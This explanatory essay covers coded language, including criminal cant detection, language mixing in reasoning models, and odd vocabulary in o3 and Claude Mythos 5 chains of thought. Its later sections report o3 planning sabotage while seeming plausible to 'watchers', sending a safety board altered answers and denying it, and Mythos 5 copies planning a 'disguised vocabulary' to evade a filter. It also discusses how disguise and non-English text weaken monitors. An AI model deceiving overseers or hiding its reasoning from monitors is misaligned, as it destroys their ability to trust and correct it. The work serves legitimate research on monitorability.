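Like the thieves at the Old Bailey, criminals on the internet often use innocent words as code. On Silk Road, an online drug market, "popcorn" could mean marijuana. *Reading Thieves’ Cant* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes Cantreader, a program built to find such words automatically. It infers a word's meaning from the words around it. People who mention popcorn as a snack tend to write "eat" or "chocolate" nearby, while drug dealers tend to write "buds".

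Cantreader represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers calculated from the words that appear around it. It calculates one vector from a criminal forum and another from Reddit, an ordinary discussion site, and measures how similar they are. For "popcorn" the similarity was 0.256, where 1 would mean identical use. The similarity could be low only because Reddit users use the word in a peculiar way, so the program also compares Reddit with Wikipedia. The similarity for "popcorn" in that comparison was 0.474. Cantreader flags a word if the similarity is unusually low in the first comparison but not in the second. It then tries to assign the word to a category, and it gave a 93 per cent probability that "popcorn" was a kind of marijuana.

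The researchers ran Cantreader on about 376,000 discussion threads from four criminal forums, dating from 2008 to 2016. It reported 3,462 jargon terms, and a quarter of the threads contained at least one. It found 598 (77 per cent) of 774 terms that the researchers already knew to be jargon. They checked 200 of its other discoveries by hand and confirmed 182 (91 per cent).

Some of Cantreader's misses reflected problems with the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of code words more than with the tool itself. The list gave "car" as a term for cocaine, but the researchers found nobody on the forums who used it that way. Critics had already complained that the list was decades out of date. Like Harman's glossary, it became less accurate as the vocabulary changed.

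Yuan and colleagues measured that change on one hacking forum, where about 25 new terms appeared each month. Many of the terms that Cantreader found were abbreviations, deliberate misspellings or the names of hacking tools, such as "zeus" and "athena". A new tool needs a name whether or not anyone is watching, so not every new term replaced a word the police had learned. Some terms also lasted, such as "ccs" for credit cards, which criminals were using in 2008 and still using in 2016.

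### Language models as decoders

Cantreader needed a large collection of text from places already known to be criminal, but a language model can try to explain a single post using what it learned in training. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on two extremist forums, the misogynist Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Specialists in these groups' rhetoric judged 3,050 words from each forum and marked those that belonged to its private vocabulary. Seven language models then tried to do the same.

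The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are genuine terms (precision) with the share of genuine terms that are flagged (recall). The best model, Llama 3.3, scored 80.0 per cent for Incels and 64.4 per cent for Stormfront. The gap may be misleading because the Incels list had 1,401 genuine terms and the Stormfront list only 399. A program that flagged every word would have scored about 63 per cent for Incels and 23 per cent for Stormfront.

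Llama 3.3 explained a word from Incels correctly 44.7 per cent of the time when given only the word and a definition of in-group language. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it was right 90.3 per cent of the time. The forum's way of forming words helped, because 570 of its 1,401 terms contain one of seven common elements, and a model that knows these elements can work out a new combination. Speakers of old cant formed words in a similar way, making dozens from *cheat*.

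The errors could be serious. In one post, Llama 3.3 interpreted the forum's word for suicide as "forming romantic relationships", and a phrase for the mass murder of women as extreme emotional distress. A moderator who relied on this translation would have had no reason to worry. De Kock and colleagues suggest that developers may have contributed to the problem by removing toxic text from training data to keep models from producing it.

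Stormfront's users also use dog whistles, ordinary expressions that have a second, often hateful, meaning for those who know it. Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 in 2023. According to de Kock and colleagues, Mendelsohn's team found that a language model explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt defined "dog whistle". This suggests that the model had learned some meanings that it didn't give without the definition. The team tested recognition in real posts on only five examples.

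Wan and colleagues had five models pick out the coded reviews in their Chinese collection, using a definition and some examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with an F1 of 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more of the coded reviews (92 per cent), but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. The two smallest models scored 0.56 and 0.46. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all five and would probably do better.

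DeepSeek also classified the kind of code each review used. Its F1 was highest, at 0.74, for strings of nonsense, but only 0.47 for real Chinese phrases that sounded like the intended one, such as "fried chicken" for "super". Nonsense is noticeably odd even when nobody can read it, whereas "fried chicken" may be meant literally. The two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained code, but when they disagreed, it was usually over whether an odd spelling was a disguise or just dialect.

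Coded reviews are also rare, making up only 19 (0.35 per cent) of the 5,391 Chinese restaurant reviews that the researchers read in full. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1 per cent of ordinary reviews would raise almost three false alarms for every coded review. A monitor looking for rare coded passages in an AI system's reasoning would have the same problem.

### The price of being understood

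Disguising a message more heavily makes it harder for a filter to catch, but also harder for the intended readers to understand. Fillies and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula, in which the writer chooses the amount of disguise, d, that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)). U(d) is the share of intended readers who understand the message, and D(d) is the chance that the filter catches it.

To test this, they wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised each one using seven methods at five levels of intensity, which made 700 versions. Seven language models tried to identify the statements as misinformation and, in a separate test, to restore the original words. Heavier disguise significantly reduced detection in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and reduced the models' ability to restore the original words in 33.

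The methods differed in how well they hid a claim from the model and how easily a reader could recover it. When the researchers replaced a single word with an arbitrary code word, GPT-4o-mini restored the original only 40 per cent of the time. But they had to replace 2.7 words on average before the model failed to recognise half of the statements as false, because it could still judge by the remaining words. A reader without the key would not have understood a sentence with enough code words to escape the filter. Altered spellings were easy to read, but the model still caught more than 80 per cent of the statements after five changes. Some other methods hid the claim while leaving most of the words recoverable.

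No people took part in this experiment. Its readers were language models with no special knowledge of the code. The researchers expect that people with a shared background could understand much more heavily disguised writing than strangers could, as Solzhenitsyn's admirers did when they recognised one name in a poem about buoys.

A group can keep its advantage only while outsiders lack that background, and the more people use a code, the more chances outsiders have to learn it. Cantreader ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 different contexts, because it cannot learn the meaning from so few. It therefore misses a code word that two people use twice, but can learn one that a whole market uses. Yuan and colleagues used the words they had learned on criminal forums to find 675 criminal discussions on Reddit, where the same words had helped people talk in public.

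A language model that reasons in a private code is its own reader, so it could avoid the exposure that comes from recruiting an audience. But each use of the code would still leave an example, and the model's developer can collect them all. For Incel vocabulary, ten examples of a word were usually enough for a language model to work out its meaning.

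## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and reasoning in mixed languages

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek had not taught the model to do this. It had rewarded the model for right answers without grading its reasoning, so this was an early case of the drift that Korbak and colleagues later warned about. The company then trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to keep to one language.

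### How the mixing arose

DeepSeek's paper on the two models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to continue text, most of it Chinese or English. DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and it wrote 16 answers to each. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. The language of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

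The training method compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns zero, and that all 16 use the markers correctly. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a right answer contains a Chinese phrase, training reinforces the phrase along with the rest of the answer. If answers that mix languages are right more often than the others, language mixing will become more common.

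During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek suggests that the model mixed languages because it was originally trained mostly on Chinese and English text. That would explain which languages it used, but not why it combined them.

### Rewarding a single language

To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a second reward during reinforcement learning:

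language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target language is English, a chain of 1,000 words that includes 100 Chinese words scores 0.9 for language consistency. DeepSeek added this score to the reward for a right answer. If a right answer is worth one point, a mixed chain that reaches it gets a total of 1.9, while an all-English chain that reaches a wrong answer gets 1. Mixing languages therefore still increases the model's reward when it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

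The formula only counts words, so a model that gave ordinary English words private meanings would still get the full reward.

DeepSeek reported that the language reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. The evidence is in the supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) with and without the reward, instead of testing R1 itself, which has 671 billion. The model kept to one language less and less during training without the reward, while its consistency held steady with it. The two versions did about equally well in mathematics, and the one with the reward did slightly worse in coding.

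This is weak evidence that making reasoning readable greatly reduces performance. The full R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, though its other training may have made up for any loss. The reward also did not eliminate language mixing. DeepSeek lists it among R1's remaining limitations and says the model might reason and reply in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

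### Counting the switches

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models switched between Chinese and English. They gave ten models the 500 problems of the MATH500 mathematics test in each language. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4 per cent of its answers to the Chinese problems and 0.6 per cent to the English ones.

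The model switched languages about seven times per Chinese problem, but only 4.3 per cent of its tokens were in English. A typical mixed answer was Chinese with some English words in it, so the number of switches makes the text sound stranger than it was.

Entropy measures how evenly a text is divided among languages. If p is each language's share of the text, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

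where Σ means adding up the terms for all the languages. For a text that is 90 per cent English and 10 per cent Chinese, the English term is −0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about 0.14, and the Chinese term is −0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.33. The total is about 0.47 bits. A text in one language has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two languages gives 1 bit. With English at 4.3 per cent, QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese problems come to roughly a quarter of a bit.

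Entropy does not depend on word order. A 100-word text with ten Chinese words has an H of 0.47 whether those words are scattered singly through the text or all come at the end. A second measure, the integration index, is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which the language changes. It could be as high as 0.20 if the Chinese words are scattered, but is about 0.01 if they all come at the end. Neither captures whether a given reader can understand the text.

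Li and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out when the mixing began.

| Model | Last main stage of training | Chinese problems with mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Continuing text | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for right answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for right answers | 29.2% |
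| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for right answers | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for right answers and one language | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues concluded that rewarding right answers triggers mixing. The Alibaba models fit this explanation. People prefer to read one language, so training on their examples and preferences suppresses mixing, and mixing returns when training rewards only the right answer. R1-Zero fits badly because it mixed languages only slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 and much less than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek's own account would suggest. Li and colleagues think this may be because they had every model choose its most likely next token at each step, which could have removed occasional switches between languages.

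More direct evidence comes from versions of another model, Tina-Open-RS1, saved during its reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training continued. Its mixed-language answers tended to be more accurate than its single-language answers to the same question, so the training method reinforced the mixed-language ones.

### Whether mixing helps a model reason

Many of the language switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning look like those of a bilingual student. In one Chinese sentence, the model used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The English word is less ambiguous than either Chinese equivalent and takes one token instead of two. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language completely when it was stuck, but it often still failed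 to solve the problem.

Harder problems led to longer answers, which had slightly more language switches per token and a larger share of the other language. A monitor would therefore encounter more mixing in long reasoning about hard problems, where a model also most depends on writing out its steps.

Li and colleagues tested whether the mixing was useful by blocking every English token while the model answered Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. They also trained a small program to predict which language switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

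The 5.6-point loss probably overstates how much a model gains from mixing languages. Blocking tokens forces a model to write text it wouldn't normally write, and a model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might not need the English words. But the loss suggests that switching to English helped this model reason.

Other models mix languages because they learned to reason in one language and receive questions in another. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined the s1 models, which had learned long reasoning from only 1,000 examples, all in English. When asked in Japanese how many rolls of fibre a robe needs, one model quoted the Japanese phrase for "half of that amount" and worked out in English what "that" referred to. The researchers call this "quote-and-think". Readers of both languages can check the reasoning more easily because the original wording appears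 beside the model's interpretation.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, produced this kind of mixing on purpose. They trained two small models to answer Korean questions by reasoning in English, in Korean, or in English with key Korean terms and quotations left in. Between 5 and 20 per cent of the characters in the mixed examples were Korean. Mixed reasoning scored highest in five of six comparisons. On a test of Korean language and culture, one model scored 74.6 with mixed reasoning, 67.2 with Korean and 66.2 with English. The exception was a mathematics test, where English reasoning scored 60.5 and mixed reasoning 57.4. In two of the other five comparisons, mixed reasoning led by less than a point, and each comparison used a single evaluation, so its advantage over English is less secure than its advantage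 over Korean. In mathematics, the two models scored only 25.6 and 31.8 when reasoning in Korean.

### Newer models and more languages

In the largest study of language mixing so far, *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected 7,000 chains of thought from 15 models, using questions in 18 languages. When a non-English question led to mixing, the models usually reasoned mainly in English, but for questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai they often reasoned mainly in Chinese. A person who asked in Thai might therefore need to read Chinese to check the answer.

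Lin and Jurgens then trained three models in various ways and analysed more than 80,000 further reasoning chains. Correct answers were more common when English dominated and when the languages were mixed more evenly (higher entropy), and less common when the model switched very often (a higher integration index). These are correlations, and a model may switch often because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

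An AI rater separately scored each text's fluency (how naturally it combined its languages) and word accuracy (whether the words were right for their context). In the first collection, more fluent mixtures tended to come with worse answers, while more accurate wording tended to come with better ones. Reasoning about Burmese questions often read smoothly but used the wrong words. A monitor that checked only fluency would miss these errors. However, the rater's fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.45 with human scores on a separate set of texts.

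Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, gave recent open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia 1,000 questions, including some in Greek. The models never reasoned in Greek. They could answer a Greek user correctly while reasoning in a language the user might not be able to read. After training on about 59,000 examples of Greek reasoning and a similar number of direct answers, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98 per cent of the time.

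This change did not clearly lower accuracy. The best of 15 retrained versions scored 76.5 per cent on the Greek test, against 77.2 for the original. Repeating one training run from a different random starting point changed the score by as much as 7.7 points. Variation that large could hide a small loss of accuracy. It could also account for the "slight degradation" in DeepSeek's experiment, if DeepSeek's training runs varied as much. However, *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that controlling the reasoning language lowered accuracy, so the effect probably depends on the model and on how developers impose the language.

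Kirouane and Petrocheilos also applied reinforcement learning to a Greek-trained model without rewarding it for using Greek, and it still reasoned in the right language 98.2 per cent of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't always make a model stop using a language it has learned to reason in.

### Whether mixing hides anything

Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called R1-Zero's mixed outputs hard to decipher. Fabien Roger, who co-wrote *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, disagrees, saying that R1-Zero usually reasoned in plain English and that people who know both languages can follow its reasoning when it switches between them.

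Roger is right about the mixing that researchers have observed. Angloromani excludes outsiders because few of them know its Romani words, whereas over a billion people and capable language models can read Chinese. A developer can also translate the text before passing it to a monitor. DeepSeek didn't penalise anything in R1-Zero's reasoning, so training created no pressure to hide it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains every step needed to reach the answer. An AI rater scores both from 0 to 4. Reasoning entirely in another language gets 0 for legibility, but it can still get 4 for coverage if its translation would contain every step.

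They applied this to five models' correct answers to difficult questions. The rater detected a foreign language only in R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese but still scored 99.2 per cent of the maximum for legibility. Mixing was too rare in this sample to affect the score much.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, but the R1 result turned out to be largely a technical fault. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment through a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to about 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4 per cent had scored above 7 in the original paper. R1 also got more answers right, which suggests that the first company had set the model up badly. The original author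 accepted this explanation. The new run did not cover R1-Zero or QwQ, so the claims about them remain unsettled.

Rare human languages would hide a model's reasoning better than common ones, but models often reason worse in them. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that the s1 models reasoned worse in languages with little training text, and the Korean results are consistent with this. The Greek experiment shows that training can narrow this gap, though in that case the developers chose the language and so knew what it was.

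AI monitors have weaknesses in less common languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the safety of over 60,000 model responses, and bilingual people checked 5 per cent of them. Their agreement with GPT-4o, measured by a statistic called kappa, was about 0.64, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) likewise found AI judges promising as a first check but concluded that people were still necessary for subtle cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably do better.

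Mixed text can also confuse a monitor that reads each language well. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes an AI evaluator with a separate pass mark for each language. The evaluator misjudged mixed Hindi and English because it misidentified the language and applied the wrong mark. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, addresses the problem of classifiers treating text as more dangerous merely because it is in a non-Latin script. A monitor with that fault would raise false alarms over harmless Chinese or Hindi.

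These studies tested judgements of prompts and answers. Monitoring a chain of thought also depends on how closely the model's answer follows its written reasoning, which varies with language too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted errors into it, then checked whether the answers changed. The models relied on their reasoning more in some languages than in others, so a monitor may learn less about the answer in some languages, even from a perfect translation.

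## The unusual vocabulary in the reasoning of o3 and Claude Mythos 5

English readers can't always follow the reasoning of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, whereas people who read both Chinese and English can usually follow R1-Zero's mixed reasoning. o3's chain of thought can pass from plain English into strings such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". According to Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, people online call this language "Thinkish". They have worked out likely meanings for a few words, such as "fudge" for sabotage and "cunning" for getting round a restriction. Other words seem to change meaning from place to place, and nobody has worked out what some combinations mean.

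Much of what outsiders know about this language comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo has worked with OpenAI and so has read raw reasoning that the public doesn't see.

### Words thousands of times more common than normal

For a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Apollo and OpenAI identified the strangest words in o3's reasoning by comparing word frequencies with those in web text from 2017. Language models had not yet written much of what was online. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" appeared 8,344 times as often as in normal text when o3 was answering science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. These multiples are so large partly because the word is normally rare. If it made up one word in ten million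 of ordinary text, 8,344 times that rate would be about one word in 1,200.

Bronson Schoen, who led Apollo's side of this work, said in *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the model at first used words like these about as often as they appear on the web, then came to use them far more often as OpenAI trained it to solve problems. The words varied by task, with "illusions" dominating some tasks and "marinade" much more frequent in others.

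Some of the words are easy to understand. The model often wrote "let's craft" when it was about to compose an answer, and it used "Myself", with a capital M, apparently to mean the particular copy that was running rather than ChatGPT in general. "Illusions" is much harder to understand. It sometimes appeared in phrases close to normal English, such as having "illusions of passing" a test, and sometimes in the phrase "disclaim illusions", which Schoen could not explain.

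Schoen estimates that the model uses many of these terms in ways that make sense about a third of the time. He has probably read as much of this text as anyone, but he did not count the uses. He also warns that the uses he understands are the ones closest to ordinary English, so he could be missing others that follow a rule he hasn't noticed.

The model could also get stuck repeating words. In one passage that 1a3orn quotes, it repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then continued in readable English.

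### Ordinary words that changed their meaning

A word count easily picks out "marinade" in a physics problem because the word is unexpected there, but it is much less likely to pick out a common word that has changed its meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo report finding several such words while studying what they call metagaming, or reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised instead of about the task itself.

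Researchers compared versions of o3 saved at different points in its training, before any safety training. The early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario they had been given. In a game, for example, an early version might use "scoreboard" for the score in the game, and a later one for whatever was grading the model. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this.

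Names could change in the same way. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI and Apollo add that this may not have been a simple mistake, because the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. In five of the alignment tests they studied, the model they were examining mentioned Redwood more often than OpenAI.

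"Watchers" resembles a human private register more than "marinade" does. The sentences that use it make sense and follow English grammar, and its new meaning is so close to the old one that a reader may not notice the change. Thieves' cant used "gammon" and "pastry-cook" similarly. Cantreader's method might catch such a change where a simple count would not. But unlike the thieves, who had agreed on their words with each other, the model was writing for itself, and a person who guessed that "watchers" meant the people checking its work would usually have been right.

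### Claude Mythos 5 and the card puzzle

In October 2025 a researcher who writes as Jozdien, commenting on 1a3orn's post, listed several companies' models with strange reasoning and said that, as far as he knew, only Anthropic's had none. By June 2026 that was no longer true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model's reasoning is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. The reasoning is often telegraphic or full of jargon, and in rare cases it is almost completely illegible.

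Anthropic used older Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Claude Mythos 5's training, and researchers read some of the results. In a few kinds of task, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emoji when its reasoning ran very long. This was worst on a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible.

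In the example Anthropic printed, hyphens join almost all the words, arrows and card symbols replace much of the grammar, and rows of skulls appear throughout. Someone who plays patience can still guess at parts of it. "K♣→t2" looks like a move of the king of clubs to the second column. A "cell" seems to be a space for storing a card. The skulls tend to follow the discovery that all the cells are full. The passage also contains the German word "verdammt" ("damned") and a long scream. It looks more like a person's notes after hours on the same puzzle than like noise.

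The model typically went back to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. So it could still write plainly, and its style depended on what it was about to do.

Anthropic also looked for illegible reasoning after training, in about 2,900 test sessions each for Mythos 5 and three older Claude models. An AI judge scored the sessions for "illegible thinking", which is hard to follow and unlike human writing, and for "unfaithful thinking", which would surprise someone who had read only the model's replies. Mythos 5 showed illegible thinking clearly more often than all three older models. It showed unfaithful thinking about as often as two of them and much less often than the third.

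The second result is less reassuring than it looks, because a judge that can't follow a passage can't tell whether it contradicts the reply. The unfaithfulness score is therefore least reliable where the reasoning is hardest to read. The judge was another Claude model, Mythos Preview, which might understand Mythos 5's shorthand better than a person would. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare the judge's interpretations with human ones.

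### Pressure to be brief

A simple explanation for dense text is that developers reward models for using fewer words. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether such a reward changes a model's grammar. They studied models' replies to people, not their chains of thought. Early users of Mythos 5 had also complained that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places.

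They first collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They then counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. One is a noun used as a verb, as in "calendar it". Another is an inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." They also looked for stacks of three or more nouns, related words far apart in a sentence, pairs of words that never occur together in a large sample of human writing, and clauses that leave out "that".

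All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects of this kind than people did in film subtitles, on question-and-answer sites or in student essays. They also used rare combinations of words more often than the students, the only group the researchers compared them with on this feature. In conversation, most of the models stacked more nouns and left out "that" more often.

Clark and colleagues tested whether the models wrote this way only because their content was more complicated. They used another program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common, so the models could have expressed the same content more simply. Machine translation makes any writer's style plainer, but it changed the text of two older Llama models much less. In the Olmo family, the rare word combinations were more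 marked in the model trained to follow instructions than in the basic model, and more marked still in the one trained to reason. This suggests that the later stages of training cause them.

For a direct test, they took a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and had it turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence had two correct versions, and one was usually shorter because it left out an optional word such as "that". In outline, reinforcement learning then gave each answer a score:

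score = correctness − λ × length − β × drift

Here λ (lambda) sets the penalty for length, and β (beta) sets the penalty for departing from how the model wrote before this training. With β at zero, every length penalty tested made the model use the short version almost every time, including in over 98 per cent of cases for two constructions with an optional "that". People sometimes include "that", and are more likely to when what follows is hard to predict. With β at 0.04, the model moved towards the short version more gradually.

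The model also began to drop "that" from phrases it had not practised, such as "sure that". It shortened only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when β was zero.

When Clark and colleagues repeated the training with neither penalty from three random starting points, the share of short versions ended up anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Both versions earned the full reward, so the model had no incentive to prefer either, and its style could settle almost anywhere without any pressure to be brief.

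This small model dropped the word "that" but kept writing ordinary English, a much milder change than producing rows of skulls. Pressure for brevity could still explain some of Mythos 5's telegraphic notes, but it is a poor explanation for o3's. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Schoen, pointed out that a strong penalty for length should eliminate repetition first, yet o3 copied out whole questions and wrote the same word over and over.

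Developers can also reverse at least some of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the earlier Opus 5 in 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. These comparisons covered the models' replies, so we can't infer from them whether the models' reasoning also became easier to read.

### Drift and leftover habits

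Schoen thinks o3's vocabulary became unusual mainly because nothing pushed its reasoning back towards standard English. The model had plenty of room to write and developed shorthand, and no reader objected. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* similarly argues that repeating a word several times can't be more efficient than English, and looks more like a language drifting because nobody has a reason to stop it.

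If drift were the whole explanation, a developer could force the model back into standard English without making it worse at its work. 1a3orn doubts that it is, because forcing the change seems to reduce performance somewhat. But the best-known evidence of a reduction, DeepSeek's "slight degradation", is too weak to rule out drift as the whole explanation.

Drift doesn't explain why particular words became so common. 1a3orn suggests that models picked up some of them by chance. If a model happens to babble in the middle of a long problem and then solves it, training reinforces the babbling along with the rest of the reasoning, as it did with R1-Zero's Chinese phrases. 1a3orn calls such habits "spandrels", after the biologists' term for features that evolved as by-products of other features.

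Meta reports in its paper on the coding model CWM that gibberish usually lowered the model's reward and became rarer early in reinforcement learning. It could increase again later, when some attempts that contained gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. Schoen quotes the paper in a comment on 1a3orn's post.

Jozdien favoured a version of this theory when he was finishing his paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. He thought the strange tokens were not part of the reasoning but could still help a little, perhaps by giving the model extra passes through its network in which to compute. If so, removing them should make the model slightly worse. The technical fault behind his R1 result now makes the paper weaker evidence for any explanation of what R1 wrote.

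A habit could also begin by accident and become useful later. 1a3orn proposes that a run of nonsense might help a stuck model by putting some distance between it and the reasoning it keeps repeating. The "going insane" passage fits this, since the model recovered right afterwards. Schoen also suspects that training first made the words frequent and that the model then found occasional uses for them. If both are right, "illusions" may have no single meaning even within one chain of thought.

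### Whether the words hide anything

If o3 had used these words to hide its thinking from people, it should have used them more when it had something to hide. "Marinade" is slight evidence against this, because it was more common on science questions than on alignment tests. Schoen says the strange terms as a group were also more common on science questions. The comparison is crude, since the two sets of questions differ in many other ways, but the pattern is hard to explain as concealment.

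The model also wrote openly about its bad behaviour. In one passage it planned to sabotage a task and, in the next few lines, wrote that it wanted "to appear plausible to watchers". "Watchers" was probably not a code word, because a model trying to hide its meaning would have had more reason to disguise "sabotage".

Schoen describes a longer example from o3's training. The model filled in a survey about which extra powers a future copy of it should have, then had to send the same answers to a safety board that would refuse the powers if the model seemed too eager for them. Its reasoning repeatedly used the words "vantage" and "illusions", but it also called the request a "disguised test of deception" in plain English. The model then sent the board different answers and later claimed they were the same. A monitor would easily have found the deception, but it might have struggled to identify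 the motive.

This ambiguity causes practical problems even if nobody intended it. Schoen says the slowest part of the work on the 2025 paper was checking transcripts to make sure apparent misconduct had no innocent reading. A sceptic can always argue that the model was confused. The defence lawyer in the 1789 counterfeiting trial made a similar objection about "bulls" and "bobs".

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning, and about as good at controlling what its reasoning contained. If its dense style was a way of hiding its intentions, it was not very effective.

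In the one clear case of intended concealment, Anthropic had several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems and accidentally put some of them in the same workspace, where they began shutting down each other's processes. Some copies wrongly concluded that a filter was searching their reasoning for forbidden words and killing their processes when it found one, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". Anthropic observed this only once, and the copies had announced their plan in language that its monitoring could read. But it shows that the model can think of changing its words to avoid a monitor, as TikTok users do when they write "seggs" for "sex", without anyone suggesting it.

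Schoen finds messy reasoning more reassuring than tidy reasoning. If a chain of thought is full of odd jargon, the developer probably hasn't put much pressure on the model to make it look nice, so the model has had less reason to leave out its worst ideas. This argument is sensible for o3 but less convincing for Mythos 5. Schoen reports that when the UK institute tested models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 was the least likely to mention the cheating in its reasoning. Its reasoning had also become harder to read, so a chain of thought can be untidy and still leave out the cheating.

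### Telling a private register from noise or a code

Outsiders can't run the obvious experiments on o3 because OpenAI controls the model. The company's open model, gpt-oss-120b, can't easily stand in for it because, Schoen says, it doesn't use the same strange vocabulary. He and his colleagues have not published any study of what happens inside o3 when it writes these words.

The words in a private register should follow patterns that an outsider can learn. A researcher could delete "illusions" from some passages and an ordinary word from others, then ask a language model that has seen many examples to identify where "illusions" belongs. Success would rule out random noise, but it would not prove that the word means anything, because a leftover habit can also be predictable. For example, the model might always produce nonsense when it is stuck.

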